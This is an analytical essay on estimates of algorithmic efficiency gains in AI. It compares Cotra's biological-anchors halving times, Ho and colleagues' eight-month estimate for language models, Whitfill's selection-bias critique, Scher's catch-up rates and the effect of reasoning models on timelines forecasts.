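The forecast has six halving times, one for each of six guesses about how much compute transformative AI would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra called these guesses biological anchors, and Epoch AI's guide to the model explains them. The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, and the evolution anchor on all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Three neural-network anchors assume a model that uses about as much computation per second as a brain and has the number of parameters expected for a network that size. They differ in their horizon, which is roughly how much experience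 it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped, and which ranges from seconds to years. The genome anchor also assumes about as much computation per second as a brain, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Each anchor also caps how far better algorithms can ever reduce the requirement from its 2020 level. The last column shows how soon the requirement would reach that cap if it halved at a constant rate. A reduction of one order of magnitude takes about 3.3 halvings.

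| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Cap on the total fall | Years to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 23 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 | 20 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 | 30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 | 20 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 | 27 |
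| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 | 33 |

Two years is therefore the fastest rate in the forecast, not its average. It applies to the three anchors with the highest requirements, which together carry a little over half of the weight. Cotra used slower rates for the other anchors because she reasoned that when the requirement is already low, there is less waste left to remove, so further progress should be harder and the total possible gain smaller.

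The caps eventually stop the model's exponential fall. Without them, a two-year halving time would give 40 halvings between 2020 and 2100, or about 12 orders of magnitude. The fall for the medium-horizon anchor is capped at 3 orders of magnitude, which it reaches in about 20 years.

The curve also doesn't run at full speed until it hits the cap. Cotra generally used a logistic curve for the logarithm of each quantity, which rises at a roughly steady rate and then levels off. One curve of this type, with invented settings, is

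log₁₀(efficiency) = L · tanh(st/L)

where L is the cap in orders of magnitude, s is the initial gain in orders of magnitude per year and t is the number of years. The function tanh starts out like a straight line and flattens towards 1. With a cap of 3 and an initial halving time of two years, efficiency is about 25 times its starting value after ten years, where a pure exponential gives 32. After twenty years it is about 195 times, where the exponential gives about 1,000.

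### What superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared some of their answers with Cotra's assumptions.

For one question, the superforecasters predicted how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. Their median answers imply a halving time of 1.6 years (about 19 months) between those dates. This is longer than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown measured, but shorter than any of Cotra's halving times. Some forecasters extended the past trend, while those with median and lower forecasts assumed it would slow. Their reasons included a shift of interest towards very large models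 and the possibility that a good classifier needs some minimum amount of computation. Others expected efficiency to matter more as developers ran short of compute.

The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because the superforecasters were predicting six years of progress on a narrow task, while Cotra was predicting most of a century of progress towards a general one. Cotra had lengthened her estimates for that reason. Hadshar estimated this adjustment at a factor of about 1.7 and applied it to the superforecasters' figure, which gave 2.7 years.

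This hardly changed the model's results. Even without the adjustment, the superforecasters' inputs moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected training spending to grow and compute prices to fall much more slowly than Cotra did. The caps are a likely reason the halving time mattered so little. A slower rate delays the gains from better algorithms, but the total gain over several decades is the same.

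### The 2026 retrospective

By 2026, a median around 2050 looked late to many people in the field, and Cotra had already moved hers to 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander looks for the cause using a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, with Epoch AI's estimates from real data. The forecasts had assumed that algorithmic progress would raise efficiency by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch estimated 3.0. They had assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while Epoch estimated 10.7.

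Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 shows that the forecasts put growth in actual training compute at about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch's own estimate of that growth is, by coincidence, also 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the total error comes from algorithmic progress and the rest from actual compute, so Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was the larger source of error.

The difference matters a great deal over the range of compute in the model. Effective compute takes about 22 years to rise by 12 orders of magnitude if it grows 3.6-fold a year, but about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Correcting only the algorithmic rate would shorten the 22 years to 13. With Epoch's numbers, which Crox put into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

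However, the 12-year figure assumes that efficiency keeps growing threefold a year throughout, for a total gain of about 5.6 orders of magnitude, which is more than even the evolution anchor allows. Under the medium-horizon anchor's cap of 3, efficiency would stop improving after about six years, and growth in actual compute would have to supply the other 9 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year, that would take about 16 years in total. A forecaster who accepts the faster rate therefore has to decide whether the caps should also be higher or whether developers will just reach the same caps sooner.

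### Was AlexNet too easy?

Alexander thinks the error arose because measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found the obvious improvements for matching AlexNet, which was an easy task, but frontier AI is hard and leaves more room for improvement.

The easy-task explanation can account for only part of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. The AlexNet result, a halving time of 16 months, is equivalent to a factor of 1.68 a year, so a forecaster who had used it unchanged would have assumed 1.68, not 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's decision to slow the rate makes up about 30 per cent of the gap. The easy-task explanation would have to account for the other 70 per cent, which is the difference between the AlexNet result and Epoch's estimate.

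The evidence from image classification is mixed. Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate would depend on the level of performance, so they repeated the measurement at 92.9 per cent accuracy, the level of a much better network, ResNet-50. The halving time was 17 months, almost the same as before, so a harder target didn't show faster progress, at least within image classification. The method of measurement also seems to matter. Hadshar cites a December 2022 Epoch estimate of a nine-month halving time, also for image classification.

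The choice of field is a better explanation than difficulty alone. The paper that gave the 16-month halving time also gave one of six months for translation, which is much closer to what language models do. The translation figure came from a single comparison between two systems, so Cotra had some reason to prefer the 16-month figure, which was based on six data points spanning seven years. But she then adjusted toward a longer halving time, when the translation result correctly suggested a shorter one. Epoch's factor of 3.0 a year is close to the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues later found for language models, but it is also an estimate, with the uncertainties of that kind of measurement.

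Cotra acknowledged that this part of the forecast was weak. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post that introduced the report, she described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the key charts by themselves. She also published a spreadsheet so that people could substitute their own numbers. People who later expressed confidence in a two-year halving time often left out these warnings.

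The model's calculations did not account for these warnings, though. Each anchor had a single halving time with no range. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes an objection from Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research, who argued that this made the model overconfident, and that inputs such as algorithmic efficiency should have been distributions that change over time. The evidence available in 2020 would have justified a very wide distribution of halving times. Before any cap, a halving time of 3.5 years gives a sevenfold gain in efficiency over ten years, while the six-month halving time from translation gives a gain of about a millionfold.

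## The eight-month estimate for language models

The estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of language model performance halves every eight months comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho and colleagues. They collected published results for hundreds of language models and used a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger models and datasets. Hernandez and Brown had earlier retrained a handful of image classifiers.

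Two of the co-authors, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had developed this approach in 2022 for image classifiers. They fitted a formula based on scaling laws to existing results, which gave the nine-month halving time that Hadshar cites. To divide the credit for the improvement, they used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the gains to better algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to more compute and 10 to 30 per cent to more data.

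### 231 models and three test texts

Ho and colleagues found around 410 language models in 226 papers with a reported perplexity on at least one of three standard texts: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The two WikiText benchmarks use the same Wikipedia articles for testing but have training sets of different sizes. For 231 of the models, they also had the date, size and amount of training text that the method needs. These 231 models date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude of training compute. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, so that papers with many similar models don't get too much weight. It also leaves out distilled models, so distillation does not distort this estimate.

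Researchers have reported perplexity on these texts for many years, which allows a long comparison, but they have not always calculated it the same way. In this study, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. Cleaning up the formatting of the test text can change it by about as much, and switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30 per cent in one older network. Ho and colleagues expect such differences to be mostly noise, since evaluation methods would have to become about 10 per cent more favourable every year to explain the whole trend. That is a good argument that changes in evaluation don't account for all of the progress, but a smaller drift in the same direction would still make the estimated rate too high.

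### Adding time to the scaling law

The model starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. It then assumes that better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more training data than it really has. If t is the number of years since a reference date, the effective amounts are

N_eff = N · e^(g_N·t) and D_eff = D · e^(g_D·t)

where g_N and g_D are constant growth rates. Putting these into the scaling law gives

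L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−at) + (B/D^β) · e^(−bt), where a = α · g_N and b = β · g_D

The fit estimates α, β, a and b, which give the growth rates g_N = a/α and g_D = b/β. For data, b measures how fast the loss from limited data falls each year if the dataset stays the same size, and β measures how fast that loss falls as the dataset grows if the methods stay the same. Dividing b by β converts a year of progress into an equivalent increase in data, so an error in β changes the estimated rate of progress even if b is right.

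The halving times for parameters and data are T_N = ln 2/g_N and T_D = ln 2/g_D. Compute is about 6ND, so the savings in parameters and data multiply and their growth rates add. The halving time for compute, T_C, is therefore

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

In the first version of the paper, β is 0.040 and b is 0.036, so g_D is 0.90 a year and T_D is 9.2 months. For parameters, α is 0.068 and a is only 0.004, so T_N is almost 12 years. Combining the two gives a T_C of about 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of 100 fits, each to a random resample of the models.

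These numbers are weak evidence of how the progress splits between data and parameters. Taken literally, they imply that almost all of it came from more efficient use of data, which would include better data. But resamples that give a higher a tend to give a lower b, so the total is much more stable than either part. Ho also reports in his essay for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

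### Why the interval widened

Ho and colleagues compared 15 forms of the equation, each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large fitted constants. They judged these 90 combinations by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to all the models except one, predicting the omitted model's loss, and repeating this for every model. In their preferred form, A and B differ between benchmarks and everything else is shared. They set E to zero because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. One other form predicted very slightly better, but it had more parameters and gave a separate rate for each benchmark.

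The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with different numbers. The table shows the halving time in months, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred form | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several forms pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Interval in the abstract | 5 to 14 (95 per cent) | 2 to 22 (90 per cent) |

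Ho and colleagues attribute the change to errors they corrected after rechecking the data and to a new way of pooling the different forms. The first version pooled the ten best combinations of form and regularisation strength, so the same form could appear more than once. The NeurIPS version uses each form once, at its best regularisation strength, which better reflects the uncertainty about which equation is right.

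The first abstract reports the interval for the preferred form alone, while the second reports the pooled interval. The pooled interval was already much the wider of the two in the first version, so the uncertainty grew by less than the abstracts suggest.

The range of halving times is still very wide. A halving time of 22 months means that efficiency grows about 1.5-fold a year, and one of 2 months means 64-fold. Over five years, the total gain is about 7-fold at 22 months and about a billion-fold at 2 months. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the shortest halving times.

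The study's median halving time also clearly depends on analysis choices that could reasonably have been made differently. The main analysis counts each training text once, however many times the model was trained on it. When Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes in the NeurIPS version, the median fell to between 1.7 and 5.8 months, depending on how they treated repetition and missing information. One of these variants found no statistically significant progress, but they have good reason to distrust it, because it counts the thousandth pass over a text as much as the first.

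Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method that doesn't need the scaling law. They looked for later models that matched the loss of a particular earlier one, and measured how the compute fell. The first version of the paper gave halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months for three reference models, and the NeurIPS version gave 11.7 and 16.6 months for two. They don't rely on this method because each figure is based on only a few models. The results support the claim that compute requirements fell quickly, though most of the halving times are longer than those of the preferred form.

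### The exponential is an assumption

Time enters the equation only through e^(−at) and e^(−bt), and none of the 15 forms allows efficiency to grow linearly or as a power law. The fit can therefore estimate an exponential rate, which may be fast, slow or zero, but a good fit doesn't show that efficiency grew exponentially rather than in one of those other ways.

For example, suppose that efficiency grows linearly from 1 to 11 over ten years. An exponential fitted to the yearly values would give a halving time of about 3.3 years for the compute needed, and would explain 90 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. Despite this close fit, extending the curve another ten years would give an efficiency of well over 100, whereas continued linear growth would give 21.

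The study's preferred equation explains about 91 per cent of the variation in loss among models left out of the fit. Most of that comes from the size of the models and datasets. The cross-validation errors imply that an equation with no algorithmic progress would still explain about 88 per cent. The time terms improve the predictions, which is evidence that progress happened, but the 91 per cent figure is very little evidence of the shape of its curve.

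Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress was constant, as it would be if the fall were exponential. They allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017 and usually marginal for the other years. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, and they warn that their data could easily miss a smaller one. The results fit either a constant rate or a gradual acceleration, and there is little data from before 2017.

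The transformer, introduced in 2017, shows that progress was not smooth. Ho and colleagues gave it a separate term in their model and estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. The central estimate equals nearly two years of average progress. They also estimated the halving time using only the half of the models that were not transformers. The central estimate was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from below zero to nearly three years, which is too wide to show whether progress would have been steady without the transformer.

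Ho and colleagues also tested whether the exponents α and β should vary. In the preferred form, they are the same for every model and date, so an improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. In the alternatives, the exponents differ between transformers and other networks or change over time, so the saving depends on scale and there is no single halving time. The table gives each form's average squared error in cross-validation at its best regularisation strength, where lower is better.

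| Form of the equation | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential progress, fixed exponents (preferred) | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Exponential progress, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| Exponential progress and exponents that change over time | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
| Exponents that change over time, no other progress | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

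In the paper's first version, the preferred form predicted best or nearly tied for best. In the NeurIPS version, two other forms predicted slightly better, although the main text still says the preferred form outperforms them. The differences are too small to choose between the three forms.

Ho and colleagues argue that changing exponents played only a small part. When they allowed both kinds of progress, the exponential terms accounted for most of the gain. A model with only changing exponents also did about as badly as one with no progress. This second argument is weaker in the NeurIPS version, where the model with only changing exponents had a clearly lower error than the one with no progress, though only without regularisation. The data therefore don't rule out that savings depend on scale, in which case the eight months would be an average over the model sizes people trained.

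### The 22,000-fold gain that nobody observed

The pooled estimate implies that, from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms and data reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 22,000. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so algorithmic progress accounted for a little over a third of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley analysis gave it a smaller share of the improvement in performance, between 5 and 40 per cent.

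The 22,000 figure depends heavily on the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a factor of about 7,400, and 6.1 months gives about 210,000. The slow end of the pooled interval, 22.5 months, gives a factor of 28.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data. That would have required a model from around 2014 that used thousands of times as much compute as a recent model with the same loss. Researchers in 2014 didn't have that much compute, so the absence of such a pair is not evidence against the estimate. But the figure comes from extending the fitted curve well beyond any comparison anyone has made.

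The researchers also warn against concluding from the estimate that a developer could take a large model, apply every modern improvement and get the same performance from an extremely small one. They found no compelling evidence that this is possible. Some improvements may do little at small scale, where some older networks were more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues, who trained small models with old and new methods, could account for less than a 100-fold gain at that scale. They attribute much of the difference from the eight-month estimate to improvements that save more compute at larger scale.

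### Better algorithms and bigger datasets

A more basic objection is that the effects of better methods and greater scale are hard to separate, because methods improved while models and datasets grew. The fit has to estimate the effect of scale largely by comparing bigger and smaller models from around the same date, which works only if those models were equally good in other respects.

The equation behind the eight-month estimate gives every developer the same algorithmic efficiency on any given date. In reality, some developers have better algorithms than others, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that a developer's choice of how much compute and data to use probably depends on how good its algorithms are.

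To see what this does to the estimate, Whitfill simplifies the model by assuming unlimited parameters and setting E to zero. Let ε be the amount by which a developer's data efficiency is above or below the average for its date, on a logarithmic scale. Then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt − βε

The fitted equation has no ε, so its estimate of β can have what economists call omitted-variable bias. If developers with large datasets also tend to have better algorithms, the estimate is too high because it includes some of the algorithms' effect. It is too low if those developers tend to have worse algorithms, which make large datasets look less useful than they are.

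The size of the bias depends on a quantity c, which is the covariance of ln D and ε divided by the variance that ln D has left after removing its time trend. Let g be the true rate b/β, and let s be the yearly growth of ln D. With enough data, Whitfill's result simplifies to

estimated β = β · (1 + c)

estimated rate = (g − s · c)/(1 + c)

If c is zero, both estimates are right. The estimated rate is too low if c is positive and too high if c is negative, as long as datasets have grown over time, progress is real, more data helps and c is above −1.

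Whitfill does not know whether c is positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make c positive. But a company with much better algorithms might be able to release the leading model with a modest dataset and have no reason to pay for a larger one, which would make c negative.

Whitfill ran a simulation to estimate how large the effect could be. He took the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and generated artificial losses with β at 0.37 and a true rate of 0.45 a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues found. He then fitted the simplified equation 1,000 times for each of a range of correlations between dataset size and algorithm quality.

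| Correlation | Estimated rate per year | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 9 months |
| 0 (no bias) | 0.45 | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 50 months |

With a correlation of −0.5, a true halving time of a year and a half looks like nine months, which is close to the published estimate. Whitfill cautions readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

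### What "a factor of nine" means

A large gap between two estimates of β suggests that such a bias may be present. Hoffmann and colleagues, and a later re-analysis of their results, put β at around 0.37. Those experiments varied the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, so selection could not affect them. The first version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a value of 0.04. The rate of progress is b/β, so if this β is about nine times too small and b is right, the estimated rate is about nine times too high.

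This argument divides the logarithmic rate, g, by nine, not the yearly factor, e^g. A halving time of eight months is a yearly factor of 2.8, or a g of 1.04. A ninth of that g is about 0.12, which gives a yearly factor of 1.12 and a halving time of six years. Dividing 2.8 by nine would instead give a yearly factor of 0.31, meaning the compute needed more than tripled every year. Over nine years, the corrected rate would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to a threefold one.

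Whitfill calls the factor of nine "very much a first-pass argument", because the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the discrepancy, and suggest that it comes from the range of compute in their data, where curves with high and low exponents are hard to tell apart.

Another possible reason is that the two exponents describe different things. The 0.37 applies to the loss above E, where E is the part that no predictor can remove, while Ho and colleagues set E to zero, so their exponent applies to the whole loss. On the earlier invented curve, L = 1.7 + 0.5/(C/10²²)^0.15, the part above 1.7 falls with an exponent of 0.15, but at 10²² FLOP the whole loss falls with an exponent of only 0.034. Fitting the whole loss would shrink b along with β and leave their ratio roughly unchanged. Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when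 they included E, but that fit put E at about zero for WikiText-103, so the check is inconclusive.

Whitfill's formulas also imply that selection can't explain the whole gap. A fall in β from 0.37 to 0.04 requires c to be about −0.89. Selection that strong would also have inflated b, so the true rate would be less than a ninth of the estimate. Datasets grew by much more than 13 per cent a year, and if the estimated rate is about 1, any growth above 13 per cent makes the true rate negative, which would mean that algorithms got worse.

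The eight-month estimate is still in doubt, however. Whitfill's simulation results imply that the datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. With that growth, selection that made β look about half its true size would by itself produce the whole measured rate of progress. The factor of nine is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error, but even a moderate negative correlation would distort the estimate a great deal, and nobody has measured it.

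### Ho's response

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that the assumption of equal quality across developers is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but Ho says it hardly changed the numbers. Ho still thinks the compute needed falls several-fold each year. His best guess, which includes training after the main run, is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 50-fold.

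One of his reasons is that several estimates made with different methods are all consistent with fast progress. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to train.

Ho's comparison of two models is more convincing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as its GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this corresponds to an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. At 1.12-fold a year, efficiency would not have doubled between the two releases. One pair of models on one benchmark can't establish a rate for the whole field, and the calculation depends on how steeply MMLU scores rise with compute, but the result is hard to reconcile with progress as slow as the factor of nine implies.

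Whitfill's preferred solution is to run experiments that randomly assign different amounts of compute to different algorithms. Failing that, researchers could look for events that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A chip shortage that hit some developers harder than others might be one.

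## Estimates from models released since 2023

The data behind the eight-month estimate end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put far more effort into post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or work through problems step by step. Newer estimates use benchmark scores, which reflect both kinds of training, and most give a faster rate. *The Closing Window* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ after about four years at the slow end of that range, and after less than 14 months at the fast end.

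### A line through the cheapest models

The simplest method is to choose a capability level and list the models that reach it in order of release. The researcher keeps each model that used less training compute than every earlier one, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute:

log₁₀ F = a − s·t

F is training compute, t is time in years, a is a constant and s is the number of orders of magnitude by which the requirement falls each year. The requirement falls by a factor of 10^s each year and halves about every 3.6/s months.

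Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The table shows seven of his twelve lines.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
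|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median of the twelve slopes is a 16-fold fall a year. A mean weighted by Scher's judgement is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Taking other research into account, he estimated a fall of about 20-fold a year for the recent past and the year ahead, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

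The 30,000-fold line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band and had used roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used much more compute than its capability required, not because algorithms had improved tenfold in a week. Even without Grok 3, the line implies a fall of about 3,000-fold a year, because it covers less than seven months and converting it to an annual rate magnifies any error. Comparing Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5 gives an even more extreme rate. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

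Lines fitted to few models are also unreliable. The line for a score of 10 is based on three models, and if one is left out, the estimated fall in compute ranges from 1.15-fold to ten-million-fold a year, depending on which one.

The median is therefore the better summary. Without the line at 45, the weighted mean would drop from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median would hardly change. But the median also depends on which compute figures Scher includes. It is 13-fold with only the most reliable figures and 70-fold when the least reliable ones are added.

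Several features of the method probably make the rate too high. Keeping only the models with the lowest compute favours those whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated, and a few such errors raised the estimate in an early version of the analysis to 200-fold. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed some of the lower scores earlier. The index also includes recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, that developers of the older models hardly trained for.

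As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, which implies that the compute needed fell about 40-fold a year. A higher running cost offset part of that saving, because the newer model was trained to reason at length before answering and its answers were much longer. However, the versions of the two models without that extra training also scored close to each other, which suggests that much of the saving was real.

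These lines can't show whether the fall is exponential. Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that it is, and two to eight models over at most two and a half years are too few to test the assumption.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's figures describe catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms and data raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up is easier to measure because the models exist, while measuring frontier progress requires estimating how an older method would have performed with more compute than anyone gave it.

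The two rates can differ a lot. Unlike a developer at the frontier, one who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable, may know which methods worked, and can use the existing model to help train the new one. Compute efficiency still improves at the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 yet did better on a range of benchmarks.

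The catch-up rate is the right one for a regulator who wants to know how soon smaller developers could reproduce today's best model. To estimate when a new capability will appear, a forecaster who multiplies growth in training compute by growth in efficiency needs the frontier rate. Using Scher's 16-fold or 60-fold estimate instead would probably make the predicted date too early.

Distillation is one of the main reasons for the difference. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, then 10²³ FLOP to train a small model on its outputs, and the small model is nearly as capable. The usual method counts only the second training run, so it gives a 100-fold fall in compute. A developer starting from nothing would need both runs, or 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would save nothing. A developer who already has access to the large model's outputs would need only 10²³ FLOP.

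Scher includes distilled models because later developers can normally learn from earlier models. This is reasonable for catch-up, as long as the developers of the best models don't keep them private or block competitors from training on their outputs. Excluding distilled models is also difficult, since companies often don't disclose how they trained a model, and training data can pass back and forth between models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on data from an early version of its reasoning model R1, then built the released version of R1 on V3.

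### Estimating what compute buys

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used their combined index of capability to separate the effect of compute from everything else. Their model is

C = k · log F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is a model's capability on the index and F is its training compute. The slope k is how much capability rises when ln F rises by 1, and b is the part of capability that comes from better algorithms and data. Rearranging gives F = e^((C − b)/k), so if b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

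To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that shared one training recipe, so that differences in capability came from compute alone. The three families with enough data were Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the index. With k fixed, they calculated b for every other model. Among models that set a capability record when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

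This design avoids part of Whitfill's objection to the eight-month estimate. Each model has its own b, so developers can differ in the quality of their algorithms, and those differences can't distort a slope measured within one recipe. But the slope comes from only 12 models. Using k from LLaMA 2 alone (0.20) gives a 4-fold fall a year, and using k from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12) gives a 20-fold fall. A lower k raises the result because k is the divisor in the exponent, and because less of the past improvement is attributed to compute, which leaves a larger Δb. With the uncertainty in each trend included, the estimates across families range from 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

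They tried several variations:

- Looking at the models with the highest b at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, gave 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.
- Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on which models defined the trend. This is probably too slow, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so k takes credit for some of the algorithms' effect.
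- Fitting compute and release date together by ordinary least squares gave 20-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 40. This has trouble separating the two because they rise together.
- Drawing lines through the cheapest models, much as Scher did, gave a median of 10-fold and a range of 2 to 400. The line was 3-fold a year for capabilities between 0.9 and 1.2 on the index, and 400-fold between 1.2 and 1.5.
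- Including distilled models in the main method gave 5-fold. That is slightly slower than the original 6-fold, so distillation doesn't obviously explain the fast rate, although undisclosed distillation could affect both figures.

Scher argues that the line-drawing method should have been the main one because it uses more models than the 12 that determine k. His criticism of k is fair, but the jump from 3-fold to 400-fold between neighbouring levels shows that the lines are unreliable even with more models.

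Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had tuned their models to popular benchmarks. Estimated capability was 0.12 higher on benchmarks for which a leading company had published its own scores than on the others. With k at 0.168, this is equivalent to about twice the training compute. The difference was not statistically significant, and a one-time factor of two would explain only a small part of a 6-fold yearly fall over more than two years. The check can't show how well any of the benchmarks represent practical work.

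### The gain from reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first reasoning model, a type of model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards chains that lead to correct answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how many times more pre-training compute GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably based on, would have needed to match o1. They did this by fitting an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models. This multiple, called the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

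Only part of this gain belongs in an estimate of training efficiency. Ho and Berg compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking and found that the extra training and the longer answers contributed about equally. If the combined gain is a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of about 3. The longer answers required 10 to 20 times as much output per question. The gain also depends on the task. It was large in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and close to zero on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined.

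A large one-off gain can make a short trend look much faster. A 10-fold gain spread over two years multiplies the annual rate by about 3.2, so without it a 16-fold annual rate would be about 5-fold. This is only a rough correction to Scher's median, because many of his trend lines cover less than two years and compare reasoning models with each other. Developers have also kept improving reasoning training, so some of the gain may recur.

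### Ten-fold a year and the million-fold puzzle

Ho reviewed these estimates in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, and his best guess is about 10-fold a year, which is a judgement rather than the output of a model. The estimates he collected for pre-training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars.

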